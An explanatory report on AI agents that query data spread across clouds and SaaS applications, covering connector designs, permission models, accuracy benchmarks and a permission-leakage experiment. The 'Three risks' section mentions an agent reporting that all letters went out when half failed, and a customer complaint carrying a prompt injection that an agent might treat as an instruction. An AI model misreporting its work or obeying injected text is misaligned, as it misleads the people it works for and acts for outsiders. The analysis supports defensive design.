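# Risks when AI agents act on data federated across several clouds and SaaS systems

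## How agents draw on several clouds and applications at once

Companies keep their records in many places. Customer accounts may be in a sales application, complaints in a support application, and contracts in a database that runs in another firm's data centre. An employee who needs facts from all three can open each one and copy the results into a spreadsheet. Companies now give some of that work to AI agents, meaning software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as queries and updates, to fulfil a request.

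A cloud is computing and storage that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A SaaS (software as a service) application is software that a company rents and uses over the internet, such as Salesforce, Zendesk or Slack. Each application holds its own data and permissions. A source system is any database, cloud store or SaaS application from which an agent takes data. Data federation makes data in separate source systems usable together while each system keeps its own copy and rules.

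Companies already use such agents heavily. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's query agent handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, and that thousands of OpenAI employees use an internal agent to query 70,000 datasets. It also cites a survey in which 72% of organizations kept their data in silos.

### One request across three systems

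Suppose an account manager at a software company asks an AI agent to find the customers who have open complaints and whose contracts come up for renewal next quarter, and to write to each of them. The company keeps its customer accounts and contacts in Salesforce, a sales application, and receives complaints as tickets in Zendesk, a support application. It stores contract dates in Google BigQuery, a data warehouse (a database built for analysing very large tables), and runs its email on Microsoft's cloud.

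To answer, the agent has to find the contracts that end next quarter, match each one to an account in Salesforce, look up that customer's tickets in Zendesk, and drop everyone who has no open ticket. These steps only read data, so if the agent gets something wrong, the manager can ask again. But sending the letters is a write action, meaning any step that changes something, such as updating a record, sending a message or deleting a file, and nobody can recall a letter that a customer has opened. The audience, meaning everyone who will see what the agent produces, also grows from one account manager to include every customer who gets a letter and any colleagues in the chat channel where the manager pastes the list.

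An agent reaches each source system through a connector, which consists of the code and the grant of access that let it read from or write to that system. The grant is often an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one application act in another on behalf of a user or company without a password. The agent's access depends on whose permissions it uses. Under delegated access, it acts with the permissions of the user who made the request, so a manager who may see only northern accounts gets only northern accounts. The alternative is a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent can then read whatever an administrator has allowed that program to read, and the manager's own permissions apply only if other software checks them.

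### Copies in a central index

One way to give an agent data from several systems is to copy the data into one place beforehand. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, works this way when a company uses synced connectors. An administrator sets up a connection to, say, Zendesk. Microsoft's software then reads through the source (a "crawl") and copies its items into an index in the company's section of Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Connectors overview*, each item consists of its content, descriptive data such as a title and a link, and an access control list, which records which people and groups may read or change the item. By default, the software copies accounts, contacts, sales leads, deals in progress and support cases from Salesforce. It copies Zendesk tickets with their subject, description, status and requester but, according to Microsoft,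 without attachments.

The agent searches the index by similarity of meaning. Software splits documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with related meanings have vectors that lie close together. When a question comes in, the software turns it into a vector too, fetches the nearest passages, and passes them with the question to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also covers nearby words such as "elated" and "amazed". This helps with the renewal request up to a point, because a ticket that reads "we are fed up with these invoices" will turn up even though it lacks the word "complaint".

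But the account manager asked for every customer who meets two conditions, and a search for the nearest passages returns a fixed number of good matches. Ahmed (2026) contrasts two questions in *Beyond Document Retrieval*. Retrieval can answer a question about a company's return policy because the policy is written in a document. No document contains the number of open orders that one customer has, so a system must compute it from a database. The renewal list also has to be computed from a database, at least for the contract dates.

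Copied data can be out of date. By default, Microsoft updates the Salesforce copy every 15 minutes and rebuilds it in full once a day, and the Zendesk copy follows the same schedule. Permission changes used to take longer to reach the copies than content changes did. According to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), the connectors picked up changed permissions only in the full crawl, which for most of them ran daily. If a Zendesk administrator removed someone's access to a ticket in the morning, Copilot could keep showing them the ticket until the next full crawl. Microsoft released more frequent permission updates in July 2026, which shortened the delay, but some delay will remain as long as the index relies on a copied list of permissions.

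The crawl and the user's later question run under identities with very different access. To crawl Zendesk, Microsoft requires a service account with the Admin role, because a lesser account may fail to read the data on users and groups. The person who asks the question has only their own identity in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of a company's users. Copilot checks that identity against the access control list on each copied item and leaves out what the person may not see. The index therefore holds what an administrator could read, and a filter in Microsoft's cloud determines which parts each person gets, without any involvement from Zendesk.

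The filter works only if it is set up correctly and has a complete copy of the access rules. An administrator setting up a connection can choose "Only people with access to this data source" or "Everyone", which shows all the copied records to the entire company. Microsoft warns that choosing "Everyone" by mistake can expose sensitive content, and the only remedy is to delete the connection and build it again. Microsoft also lists several Salesforce rules that the connector does not support, including sharing by sales territory, through personal groups, and through a company's own code. In Salesforce these rules mostly widen access beyond a strict default, so losing them is more likely to hide a customer from a manager who is entitled to see it than to leak data. That is safer, but the renewal list may then omit customers without any sign on the screen that they are missing.

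With this set-up, Copilot can draft the letters but cannot change anything in the connected systems unless the company adds separate connectors for actions.

### Live calls to each source

A second design leaves the data where it is and fetches it on request. Each source system needs a connector that the agent can call, and for years developers had to write a new one for every pairing of an AI product with a source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which source systems offer tools and data to agents, removed much of that work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer can put an MCP server in front of a data source, and any AI application with an MCP client can then connect to it. The server offers a list of tools, perhaps one that searches tickets and another that closes them. Companies have adopted the standard quickly. Its maintainers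 counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits when they released the current version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Signing in takes several steps, which the standard lays down in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the location of a description that leads the client to an authorization server, the program that signs users in and issues tokens.
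2. The client opens a browser window. The user signs in there and approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token for that one MCP server, and the client attaches it to every later request.
4. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that it was the intended recipient. It must reject tokens meant for any other server.

A token for the company's Zendesk server does not work at its Salesforce server. Each token also has a scope, which defines what it permits, such as reading or writing files. If the agent tries to write with a read-only token, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for a wider one. Authorization is optional in MCP, so these controls apply only where a developer chooses to use them. A company that connects an agent over MCP still has to find out whether the connection requires signing in and, if so,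 under whose account.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, uses connectors of this kind. For the renewal request, it might first call a warehouse tool and get back 60 contracts, then look up 60 accounts in Salesforce, then search Zendesk for each customer's tickets. Every result goes into the text the model works from, and the model matches the records itself as it reads. The data is as fresh as the source. The source system's permissions also apply. Anthropic states that if someone cannot open a file, channel or record in the source system, the connector cannot reach it from Claude either. This is delegated access, and it is attractive for a question like the account manager's because Zendesk and Salesforce each apply their own rules.

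Some connectors that a company sets up itself are an exception because they use a fixed credential such as an API key, a password for programs. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that everyone who uses such a connector reaches the service with the same access. If the key can read all tickets, a new employee can read them all by asking Claude. Anthropic sensibly advises using a key limited to what members should see, but a company that shares one key must still either restrict everyone to the access of the least trusted user or accept that some will see too much.

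Live connectors can often write as well as read. On company plans, an owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override the setting. The company in the example could let Claude search mail freely but require it to ask before sending any. These settings can only narrow what a person may do, so the manager still needs permission in Salesforce to change a record there through Claude. During long research tasks, Claude can call connector tools without further approval, so Anthropic tells users to switch off tools that write before they start one.

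When an agent fetches data live, the results remain in the conversation. If a manager shares a chat that includes Zendesk ticket details, a colleague can read details they might not be allowed to see in Zendesk. Zendesk checks the manager's permissions once, when the agent requests the data, and does not check who reads the chat later. Anthropic lets company owners stop users from sharing chats that involve connectors.

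Microsoft also offers live calls alongside its index, and made them generally available from late April 2026. It calls them "federated connectors", though "federated" has many other meanings. They run over MCP under the user's own identity. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* describes them as read-only and includes HubSpot, a sales application, and Intercom, a support application, among the sources. An account manager at a company with those two products could get much of the list this way, but would have to send the letters by other means.

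### One query split among several databases

The third design suits tables. A federated query engine is software that splits one query into parts, runs each part in its source system and joins the results. Databricks, a data platform company, sells one under the name Lakehouse Federation. Its sources include Amazon Redshift, Google BigQuery and Microsoft's Azure Synapse, so a single query can span the three largest clouds. Zendesk is not among them. Suppose, then, that the company exports its tickets every night to a PostgreSQL database, which is. The agent's language model turns the manager's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

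```sql
SELECT c.customer_name, t.subject
FROM bigquery.sales.contracts AS c
JOIN postgres.support.tickets AS t
  ON c.customer_id = t.customer_id
WHERE c.end_date BETWEEN '2027-01-01' AND '2027-03-31'
  AND t.status = 'open';
```

The engine sends the part of the query about contracts to BigQuery and the part about tickets to PostgreSQL. It also sends the filter if the source supports it, so BigQuery returns only the contracts that end next quarter. Databricks then joins the two sets of rows by customer number. Unlike retrieval by similarity, this returns every row that meets the conditions, provided the query is correct and the customer numbers are consistent across the two systems.

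The rows stay in the source databases, and according to Databricks' *What is query federation?*, the engine does not reuse stored results for these queries, so each run reads the sources again. The results can still be out of date if a source is itself a copy. The contracts are current, but the tickets come from last night's export, so a complaint that the support team settled this morning still counts as open.

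Permission checks happen at two levels. An administrator creates a connection, which stores the remote database's address and login, and then uses a tool called Unity Catalog to set which Databricks users may read which tables. When the manager's query runs, Unity Catalog checks the manager's permissions, and BigQuery checks those of the login in the connection. If that login is a service account that can read all contracts, BigQuery will release all of them, so any rule about who may see which contracts must also exist in Unity Catalog. Some sources allow either a person or a program to sign in. Databricks' *Run federated queries on Snowflake (Microsoft Entra ID)* covers both arrangements for Snowflake, another data warehouse.

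Paras Malhotra, security chief at Starburst, which makes a rival engine, calls the fit between these two levels "the core tension in any federated query engine". In the Help Net Security interview *Treating AI agents like service accounts for federated query security*, he says that a user blocked by the engine may still get in through a source system's own credentials if a company configures access carelessly. Starburst checks every query against its own rules first, and the source then applies its rules, so either can refuse the query. The language model plays no part in these checks, so a query that touches a forbidden table fails whatever SQL the model writes.

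Databricks' engine has read-only access to outside databases. It can produce the list of customers but cannot send a letter, so an agent that fulfils the whole request would also use a live connector to the email system. One request can therefore run under the manager's own identity in one system and under a service account in another.

### What changes when the systems belong to different providers

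If the company kept everything with one provider, it could manage its users in one directory, set permissions in one format and read one log. With several providers, the account manager has a separate user account in each system, and software has to work out that these accounts belong to the same person. Microsoft's default for Zendesk is to compare email addresses. If the manager signed up to Zendesk under an old address, the match fails until an administrator writes a custom rule. Anthropic is beta testing a partial solution, in which administrators grant access to connectors centrally through the company's existing staff directory. According to Anthropic, this determines who gets which connector and at what level of access. The sources can still have different rules about what a person may see.

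Permissions are hard to reconcile across systems because each system expresses them in different terms. Salesforce can share an account with everyone who works a sales territory, while a database grants the right to read a table and may hold no data about territories. Translating one into the other means approximating. A request may also need data that the user is only partly allowed to see. If a manager may see the contracts but only some of the tickets, someone must decide beforehand whether the agent should refuse, give part of the answer or ask.

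The same customer can also have a different identifier in each system. Acme Corp in Salesforce may be a billing number in BigQuery and an email domain in Zendesk. Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents and list mismatched identifiers among the recurring difficulties. Ahmed points out that a query with the wrong kind of identifier can be valid and still return nothing. An account manager may take that empty result to mean that Acme has no complaints.

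The logs are also spread across several systems. If a letter goes to the wrong customer, an investigator may need Zendesk's record of what the agent read, BigQuery's record of the query, the email system's record of the message and the AI company's record of what the model did. If the agent used a service account, a source's log may contain only the program's name, not the manager's. Starburst's engine records the question, the SQL, the user and the outcome together, separately from anything the model's maker keeps. Malhotra thinks this record shows what ran and for whom, but not always why, because a malicious request and a mistake in the model's reasoning can produce the same query.

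### Three risks

The most common risk is a wrong answer. The agent may miss a customer whose name differs between two systems, or include one whose complaint closed an hour ago. Neither error would be visible in the list, so the manager would have to redo the search by hand to notice it.

Permission leakage occurs when data reaches a person or system that the source system's rules would have refused. For example, an agent using a service account might show the manager complaints from a region that Zendesk hides from them. Data can also leak when the manager is allowed to see everything on the list but a later recipient is not, as when a letter to Acme quotes an internal note about its unpaid bills.

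An agent can take harmful actions once it has write access. It might send the letters to the wrong contacts, promise a discount that nobody approved, or report that all the letters went out when half failed. It may also act for someone other than the manager. For example, a customer could write a complaint containing a prompt injection, which is text designed to make an agent treat it as an instruction.

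## Wrong answers when the data sits in several databases

A renewal list with a customer missing looks like a complete one, so a company cannot tell from the answers alone how often its agent is wrong. It needs a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Ma and colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Washington and the software company Hasura built the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions over 17 datasets and four database systems. Every question needs data from at least two databases.

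### From six companies to 104 questions

The questions are based on the interviews with six companies in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, SaaS and healthcare. Four difficulties kept coming up. Answering one question may require several databases with different query languages. Identifiers may not match from one database to the next. The fact needed to answer the question may be in free text, such as the transcript of a sales call. And the agent may need specialist knowledge that the data does not contain, for example that analysts compute a share's volatility from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

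Because the companies' own data was confidential, the researchers took public datasets, which are usually clean, and made them messy. They spent about 50 hours on each dataset, from collecting the data to writing the questions and checking the answers. For a collection of book reviews, they put the book details in a PostgreSQL database and the reviews in SQLite. They changed the book IDs, so that `bid_123` in the first database became `bref_123` in the second, and gave the two ID columns different names. They also deleted the columns for publisher, language and publication date, and had a language model work those values into sentences in a text field. Other datasets use MongoDB, which stores documents, and DuckDB, which suits large analytical tables.

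Some of the alterations are too irregular for a single rule to undo. In a dataset of US government contracts, the researchers swapped lookalike characters in the award numbers, such as 0 and O or 1 and I. Each of these characters had about a one in ten chance of changing, independently in each table. A character still matches between two tables if it changed in both or in neither, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If an award number has five such characters, all five match with a probability of 0.82⁵, or about 37%, so a search for exact matches would miss nearly two thirds of these contracts. The contract amounts also vary in format. One row may read "1.5M" and the next may spell out the same sum in words.

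Of the questions, 73% involve mismatched identifiers, 84% need values from free text, and 62% need specialist knowledge. The sales dataset spans six databases, and the stock market dataset has 2,754 tables.

### How a join loses 20,000 dollars

Entity resolution means deciding which records describe the same person, company or thing. It is especially important when data sits in two places. Suppose a finance manager asks how much the customers with open complaints owe in total. Five customers have one open complaint each, and each owes 10,000 dollars.

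| Customer | Identifier in the support database | Identifier in the billing database | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | C-1041 | C-1041 | $10,000 |
| Birch | C-1042 | C-1042 | $10,000 |
| Corden | C-1043 | C-1043 | $10,000 |
| Dunmore | C-1044 | 1044 | $10,000 |
| Elling | C-1045 | CUST_1045 | $10,000 |

The agent writes the obvious query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(b.amount_owed)
FROM support.tickets AS t
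JOIN billing.balances AS b
  ON t.customer_id = b.customer_id
WHERE t.status = 'open';
```

The query engine compares the identifiers character by character, finds three pairs and returns 30,000 instead of the correct 50,000. No error message appears, because the query is valid and unmatched customers are normal, since many people with a complaint have no unpaid bill. A join that keeps unmatched customers would still return 30,000, because Dunmore and Elling would appear with blank amounts, which the sum would skip.

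Counting the customers would expose the problem, since the query started with five and returned amounts for only three. With one more query, an agent can check the count and report 30,000 dollars for three customers, with two not found in billing. The manager would at least know to ask about the other two.

Repairing the identifiers can also introduce errors. If the agent keeps only the digits, Dunmore and Elling match. But if the company once bought a competitor that also numbered its customers from 1000, two customers may have the number 1044, and the total may now include the wrong one's debt. When two records fit equally well, the agent should ask which one the manager means. Joins can also count the same debt more than once. If Acme and Birch each had a second open ticket, the original query would add their debts twice and return 50,000, which is the correct total only by coincidence.

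### What the agents scored

Ma and colleagues tested three models, each inside software that lets the model run queries and Python programs in a loop. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in a simpler loop that the researchers wrote. In the main test, the agents received a description of each database and its tables, plus hints about how the researchers had altered the data. The researchers then repeated the test without the hints, and again without the hints or the descriptions.

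| Agent | Correct with descriptions and hints | Descriptions only | Neither | Cost of the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% | $705 |

These scores are for a single attempt, averaged over five attempts at each question, and every dataset counts equally regardless of size. A second measure is how often at least one of the five attempts was right, and no agent got above 70% on it. An agent that answers a question correctly in two of five attempts scores 40% on the first measure and 100% on the second, but a manager who asked five times would still have to work out which answers to believe.

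Scores varied widely between datasets. All three agents got 93% on the book reviews, but none got more than 18% on the software vulnerability records, and none answered any patent question correctly. The patent records give dates in many forms, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The agents tried to extract the dates with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, but no pattern they wrote covered every form.

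The marking was also lenient, because the program checks only whether a response contains the complete right answer and ignores any errors alongside it. A list with all the right customers and three wrong ones would pass, even though an account manager using it would write to the three wrong customers too.

### Newer models on the public leaderboard

Newer models do much better. Berkeley's EPIC Data Lab and Hasura's PromptQL team, which created the benchmark, run a public leaderboard that uses an earlier version with 54 questions over 12 datasets. In September 2026, *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reported a score of 94.67%, which ranked first among 40 entries at the time of submission. The leaderboard's reference agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.51%.

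Their comparison also indicates where the gain came from. The newer Claude Opus 5 reached 84.13% in a conventional agent that the two authors built. They got the remaining ten points with the same model by adding a step before any question arrives, in which software learns which columns play the same role in a dataset. For example, `buyer_id` in one department's system and `customer_id` in another's both count as the customer identifier. When a question comes in, the software passes the model only the relevant columns and records. The agent still has to verify that two records refer to the same customer.

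The higher-scoring agent cost about $83 for one pass through the 54 questions, compared with roughly $56 for the conventional agent. Some of that money went to checking answers. In several runs that Torres and Mills inspected, the agent had the right answer after three to five tool calls and then made about 15 more to verify it. Torres and Mills have not released their code, so other companies would have to build something similar themselves.

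Agents can now solve the patent questions at least some of the time. These questions account for 15 of the 270 attempts in the leaderboard test, and Torres and Mills's system failed only 12 attempts in total. But the test's 54 questions leave out five datasets of ten questions each, including the government contracts with their scrambled award numbers and the software vulnerabilities. A leaderboard score of 95% therefore can't be compared directly with the 57% for GPT-5.5, which came from a different set of questions.

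### Why the agents went wrong

Two of the researchers read 30 failed attempts on the book reviews and defined five kinds of failure. They then had GPT-5 sort 196 failed attempts from the main test, one for each question an agent had got wrong. Of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, GPT-5 classified 57% as faulty implementation, 31% as a wrong plan and 11% as the wrong choice of data.

Faulty implementation means the agent had the right data and a sound plan but carried the plan out badly. For example, an agent looking for a book's publication year wrote a pattern that matched part of the ISBN. In data about cancer patients, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so the results listed some women as men.

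An agent that executes a wrong plan perfectly still gets a wrong answer. One agent, asked for average review ratings by decade, averaged the books' average ratings instead of averaging all the reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has nine three-star reviews, that method gives 4.0, while the average over all ten reviews is 3.2. *Evals for Data Agents*, hamel.dev's summary of a talk by benchmark co-author Shankar, reports that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it. That habit would be harmful when identifiers don't match, because an agent can discover the mismatch only after looking at both tables.

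The exact percentages are uncertain. One of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications and agreed fully with 20, partly with three and not at all with seven. When a second model, GPT-5.4, classified the same attempts, it attributed 42% to the plan, compared with GPT-5's 31%. The two models' agreement on the three main causes was between 0.42 and 0.46 on a standard scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But both models and the human reviewer ranked the causes in the same order, so it is fairly safe to say that choosing the wrong data was the least common of the three.

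That may be partly because the agents in the test always knew which databases a question concerned. A company with hundreds of databases can't assume its agents will know this. In *DSABench* (2026), a newer benchmark with 815 tasks, the agent must first work out which databases it needs from a catalogue of 66 candidates on average. In 618 of the tasks, it needs several together.

Removing the hints changed the scores by only one to four points, and two of the three agents did slightly better without them. Each hint covers a whole dataset, so it can mislead an agent on a question where it does not apply. On one question about sales data, an agent had the right answer, read the hint about altered identifiers, concluded that it must have missed something and reported a wrong answer instead. Without the hint, it got the question right in two out of five attempts.

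The government contracts showed the opposite effect. Agents with the hint worked through the scrambled award numbers row by row. Agents without it never noticed anything was wrong. Without the hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 39 tool calls per attempt instead of 54, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 23 instead of 49, and both returned wrong answers. A company that monitors only errors and long-running queries would have counted those attempts as successful.

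### How small errors add up

An agent that is reliable on each source can still be unreliable on a question that needs several. Suppose it handles each source correctly 95% of the time, its errors on different sources are independent, and the final answer is right only if it handles every source correctly. The answer is then right 90% of the time with two sources (0.95²), 86% with three and 66% with eight. Tasks in DSABench need about three databases on average and eight at most.

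Real errors are not fully independent. An agent that misunderstands "open complaint" may make the same mistake in every system. If all its errors coincided, it would still be right 95% of the time however many sources it used. If they never coincided, each added source would lower accuracy by five points, to 85% with three sources and 60% with eight. The multiplied figures lie between these limits, closer to the lower one.

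If careful work raises accuracy to 99% per source, an answer from eight sources is right 92% of the time, again assuming independence.

### Outdated copies and rules found only in documents

The databases in Ma and colleagues' test are messy but static, whereas a company's data changes and old versions stay around. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Google (2026) built software that simulates a company day by day and keeps a hidden log of every change. The result is a set of databases, documents and catalogue entries with a history, plus questions whose answers the researchers can check against the log.

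One example is a coffee shop that starts to record each customer's choice of milk on the third day. The software freezes a copy of the old sales table, adds a milk column to the live table, leaves it blank for earlier sales, and writes a memo about the new menu. A week later, a second memo announces free drinks for staff, which are recorded as sales of zero dollars. An agent that has to count the oat-milk drinks customers paid for needs the memos, because only they explain that it must use the live table, leave out the free staff drinks, and read a blank from the first two days as "not recorded", not as "no oat milk".

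In a simulated logistics firm, an auditor's copy of the invoices stops updating on day 12, and a copy of the bank transactions stops on day 18. Queries to both still return results, and the totals look plausible. The nightly export of support tickets in the renewal example would cause the same problem if it failed one night and nobody noticed.

The researchers generated seven such companies with 256 questions. The largest, a chain of coffee shops, has about 1,400 tables and as many documents. For 64% of the questions, the documents or the glossary still contain an outdated version of a rule that the agent needs.

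Claude Opus 5.5 got 54.6% right when it saw only the structure of the tables. It got 71.2% with the document that a keyword search ranked highest. It reached 86.6% as an agent that could search tables, documents and the glossary, and 88.8% with direct access to the files. The two other models in the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the much smaller Gemma 4, scored lower throughout but also gained from documents.

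The gain was largest for a simulated music store. Its policy documents exclude test accounts' nightly purchases from revenue, a rule that can't be inferred from the tables' structure. Opus 5.5 scored 15.5% there with the structure alone and 94.0% with access to the files.

The scores slightly understate what Opus 5.5 can do. In 56% of its failures with file access, it had computed the right numbers but presented them differently from the reference answer, for instance with names instead of identifiers. If those answers counted as correct, its score would be 94%.

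Some of the remaining errors would be hard for anyone to catch. One question about the coffee chain called for several figures as of August 21, 2026, including the number of bronze-tier customers in its loyalty scheme. On August 26, the simulated company had moved some customers to other tiers and overwritten the old values, though a separate history table still held them. Opus 5.5 used the current tiers in all 12 of its runs and counted 880 bronze members, when the right number was 826. In two runs the history table appeared in its tool output, but the model never queried it. The first version of the reference answer contained the same mistake, and the researchers' software corrected it only because the log recorded the August 26 change. A company that checks its agent's answers against its current tables would confirm the wrong number.

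It is less certain how much documents help in a real company, because the documents in SynthCorp are unusually explicit. Of these documents, 93% contain fragments of SQL, and 91% of the facts an agent needs come with the exact name of a table, column or code. *Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) describes a test on 107 real business questions, which a team ran more than 150 times with different background material. The agent got 32% right with table definitions alone. Ordinary documentation and hand-written descriptions of the data raised this to at most 44%. None of these set-ups got above 18% on the 61 questions that needed a join. When asked how much of the sales pipeline one conference had influenced, the agent gave a number 4.4 times too high, without indicating any uncertainty.

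The agent's score rose to 83% when Sikaria's team gave it definitions of business measures that were taken from analysts' past queries and checked against the data warehouse. Definitions written as SQL also worked better than the same definitions in English (84% against 75%), and the whole difference came from questions with joins. This fits Google's results better than it first seems to, because SynthCorp's documents contain so much SQL. In both tests, the agent did well when somebody had already written down exactly how to filter the data or combine the tables. Analysts' old queries are probably a better starting point for improving answers than new documentation, though someone has to remove the queries that follow rules the company has since dropped.

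### More records and more kinds of data

Agents read more than databases. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a Data agent that draws on Slack, dashboards, data warehouses and stored files together. Kerner (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that the company published no benchmark accuracy figures with it, so buyers have to look at tests of other systems.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Setoka*, tested agents on such a mixture, although for personal assistants and not for companies. They created ten fictional people, each with messages, notes, contacts, calendar entries and a network of acquaintances, and tried three language models with five memory systems, which store a user's data and retrieve it for the model. Their questions come in four levels:

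- a fact in a single record, such as a contact's phone number
- an event that several records describe, such as what the person was doing on the evening of April 20, which takes calendar entries, messages and location data
- a habit over many weeks, such as how often the person socializes
- a personality trait, such as how extraverted the person is

The systems did well on single facts, less well on events, and worse still on habits and traits, where the evidence is scattered over different kinds of data and long periods. The test cannot separate the causes of this decline, because judging someone's personality is harder than looking up a phone number even if all the evidence is in one file, and Zeng and colleagues measured success differently at different levels. The step from single facts to events is most relevant to company data, because questions at both levels have concrete answers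 and differ mainly in that the agent has to link records to answer questions about events. An account manager takes the same step in going from "what is Acme's phone number?" to "what went wrong with Acme in April?"

### What read-only tests leave out

All 104 questions in the Data Agent Benchmark can be answered by only reading data, and the agents in SynthCorp could not change data either. Ma and colleagues also left out questions that depend on email, web search or other outside services, because live services would make the test impossible to repeat. The companies they interviewed often used such services. The benchmark runs on freely available database software without rules about who may see what, so a high score does not show whether an agent respects permissions.

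Both teams also removed ambiguity from their questions. Ma and colleagues reworded any question that their reviewers understood differently, and Google's software added details to a question until only one answer fitted. This makes the scores dependable, but an account manager may type "check what Acme owes" when the company has two customers called Acme. The tests don't measure whether an agent would ask which customer was meant or just guess.

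The tests also don't measure the consequences of a wrong answer. If the finance manager doubts the 30,000 dollar figure, she or he can still correct it with another query. But an agent with write access might already have sent payment reminders to four customers, including one who owes nothing but shares a number with Dunmore.

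## Checking permissions when one question spans two data stores

The Data Agent Benchmark counts only wrong answers, but an agent can also give a correct answer to someone who should not have it. In August 2026, Ahmed published a small experiment on this problem that used two data stores and a set of access rules.

### Twenty-one questions and four roles

Ahmed filled the two stores, one for operations and one for compliance, with artificial data and put 21 questions to them on behalf of users in four roles. A separate reference program used the access rules and hand-checked queries to work out the right outcome for each question, which could be an answer, a refusal or a request for more information.

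Two agents handled the same questions. The direct agent turned each question into a query and ran it. The staged agent did more before it ran anything:

1. A policy gate checked whether the user's role allowed the requested data.
2. Entity binding matched each name in the question to a single record, choosing only among records the user was allowed to see.
3. Validation checked that the tables and columns existed and that the planned join made sense.
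4. If the question was still ambiguous, or the data could not answer it, the agent declined.

| Measure | Direct agent | Staged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, over all 21 questions | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Correct answers, on questions both agents answered | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Access violations | 7 | 0 |
| Leakage rate | 0.33 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong answers | 8 | 0 |
| Accuracy of refusals | 0 | 1.00 |

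These results fit a set of ten questions that had an answer and eleven that the agent should have declined. Both agents got nine of the ten right. The direct agent also answered all of the other eleven, so it scored 9 out of 21, or 0.43. The staged agent declined all eleven and scored 20 out of 21, or 0.95. The whole improvement therefore came from declining, and the staged agent was no better at writing queries.

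The zero in the violations row is unsurprising, because a program that checks the rules before every query will not break them if the rules are complete and the code works. The direct agent's leakage rate of 0.33 (7 out of 21) depends on how many forbidden questions Ahmed included. With 21 more harmless questions, it would have been 0.17, so a company can't use the study to estimate how often its own agent would leak data. The study does show that skill at writing queries doesn't protect against leaks, because the direct agent was right nine times out of ten when it was supposed to answer and never refused.

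Both agents also received the same ready-made interpretation of each question. That makes the comparison fair, but it removes a step at which real agents go wrong. For example, a model might label a question as being about orders and then write a query that also reads the compliance store. A gate that checks only the label would let the query through. Ahmed recommends repeating the permission check when the query runs, which would catch this query.

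The timings suggest that the measured part of Ahmed's experiment contained no language model. The direct agent took 0.402 milliseconds per answer and the staged agent 0.351. By comparison, Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured about 450 milliseconds for one response from a very small model on their own hardware, and three to seven seconds from a commercial service. Ahmed's experiment is therefore best read as a test of where to put the checks, and it provides little evidence of how a model behaves around them.

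The order of the checks matters too. If a user asks about Acme and the company has two customers with that name, the agent has to ask which one the user means. If it asks before checking permissions, the question may reveal a confidential customer. Ahmed's design removes records the user isn't allowed to see before offering a choice.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

A policy gate is useful only if it knows who is asking. As the account manager's renewal request showed, an agent can query each source with the user's own identity (delegated access) or with one stored credential, usually that of a service account. Suppose a company has these records in its two stores:

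| Record | Store | Maria, account manager | Tom, compliance officer | Agent's service account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's 12 open orders | Operations | May read | May not read | May read |
| Acme's sanctions investigation | Compliance | May not read | May read | May read |
| Birch's 3 open orders (another region) | Operations | May not read | May not read | May read |

Maria asks the agent why Acme's orders are on hold. If the agent uses her identity, the operations store returns the 12 orders and the compliance store denies access. If it uses the service account, both stores return data, and the agent tells her that Acme is under investigation. Both stores apply their permissions correctly, because the service account may read both records. Maria has done nothing wrong, and no log shows a denied request.

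Security engineers call this a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The deputy in Hardy's "nearly true story" was a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

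The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but this complicated the system, and some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, where the user gives the program a permission for one file along with the request, so the program doesn't need to use its own authority on the user's behalf. Delegated access works similarly, since the token that reaches the source carries Maria's rights.

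*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a case where an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent has permission but the user does not. In the table, Maria's question about Acme fits this definition, as would any question she asked about Birch.

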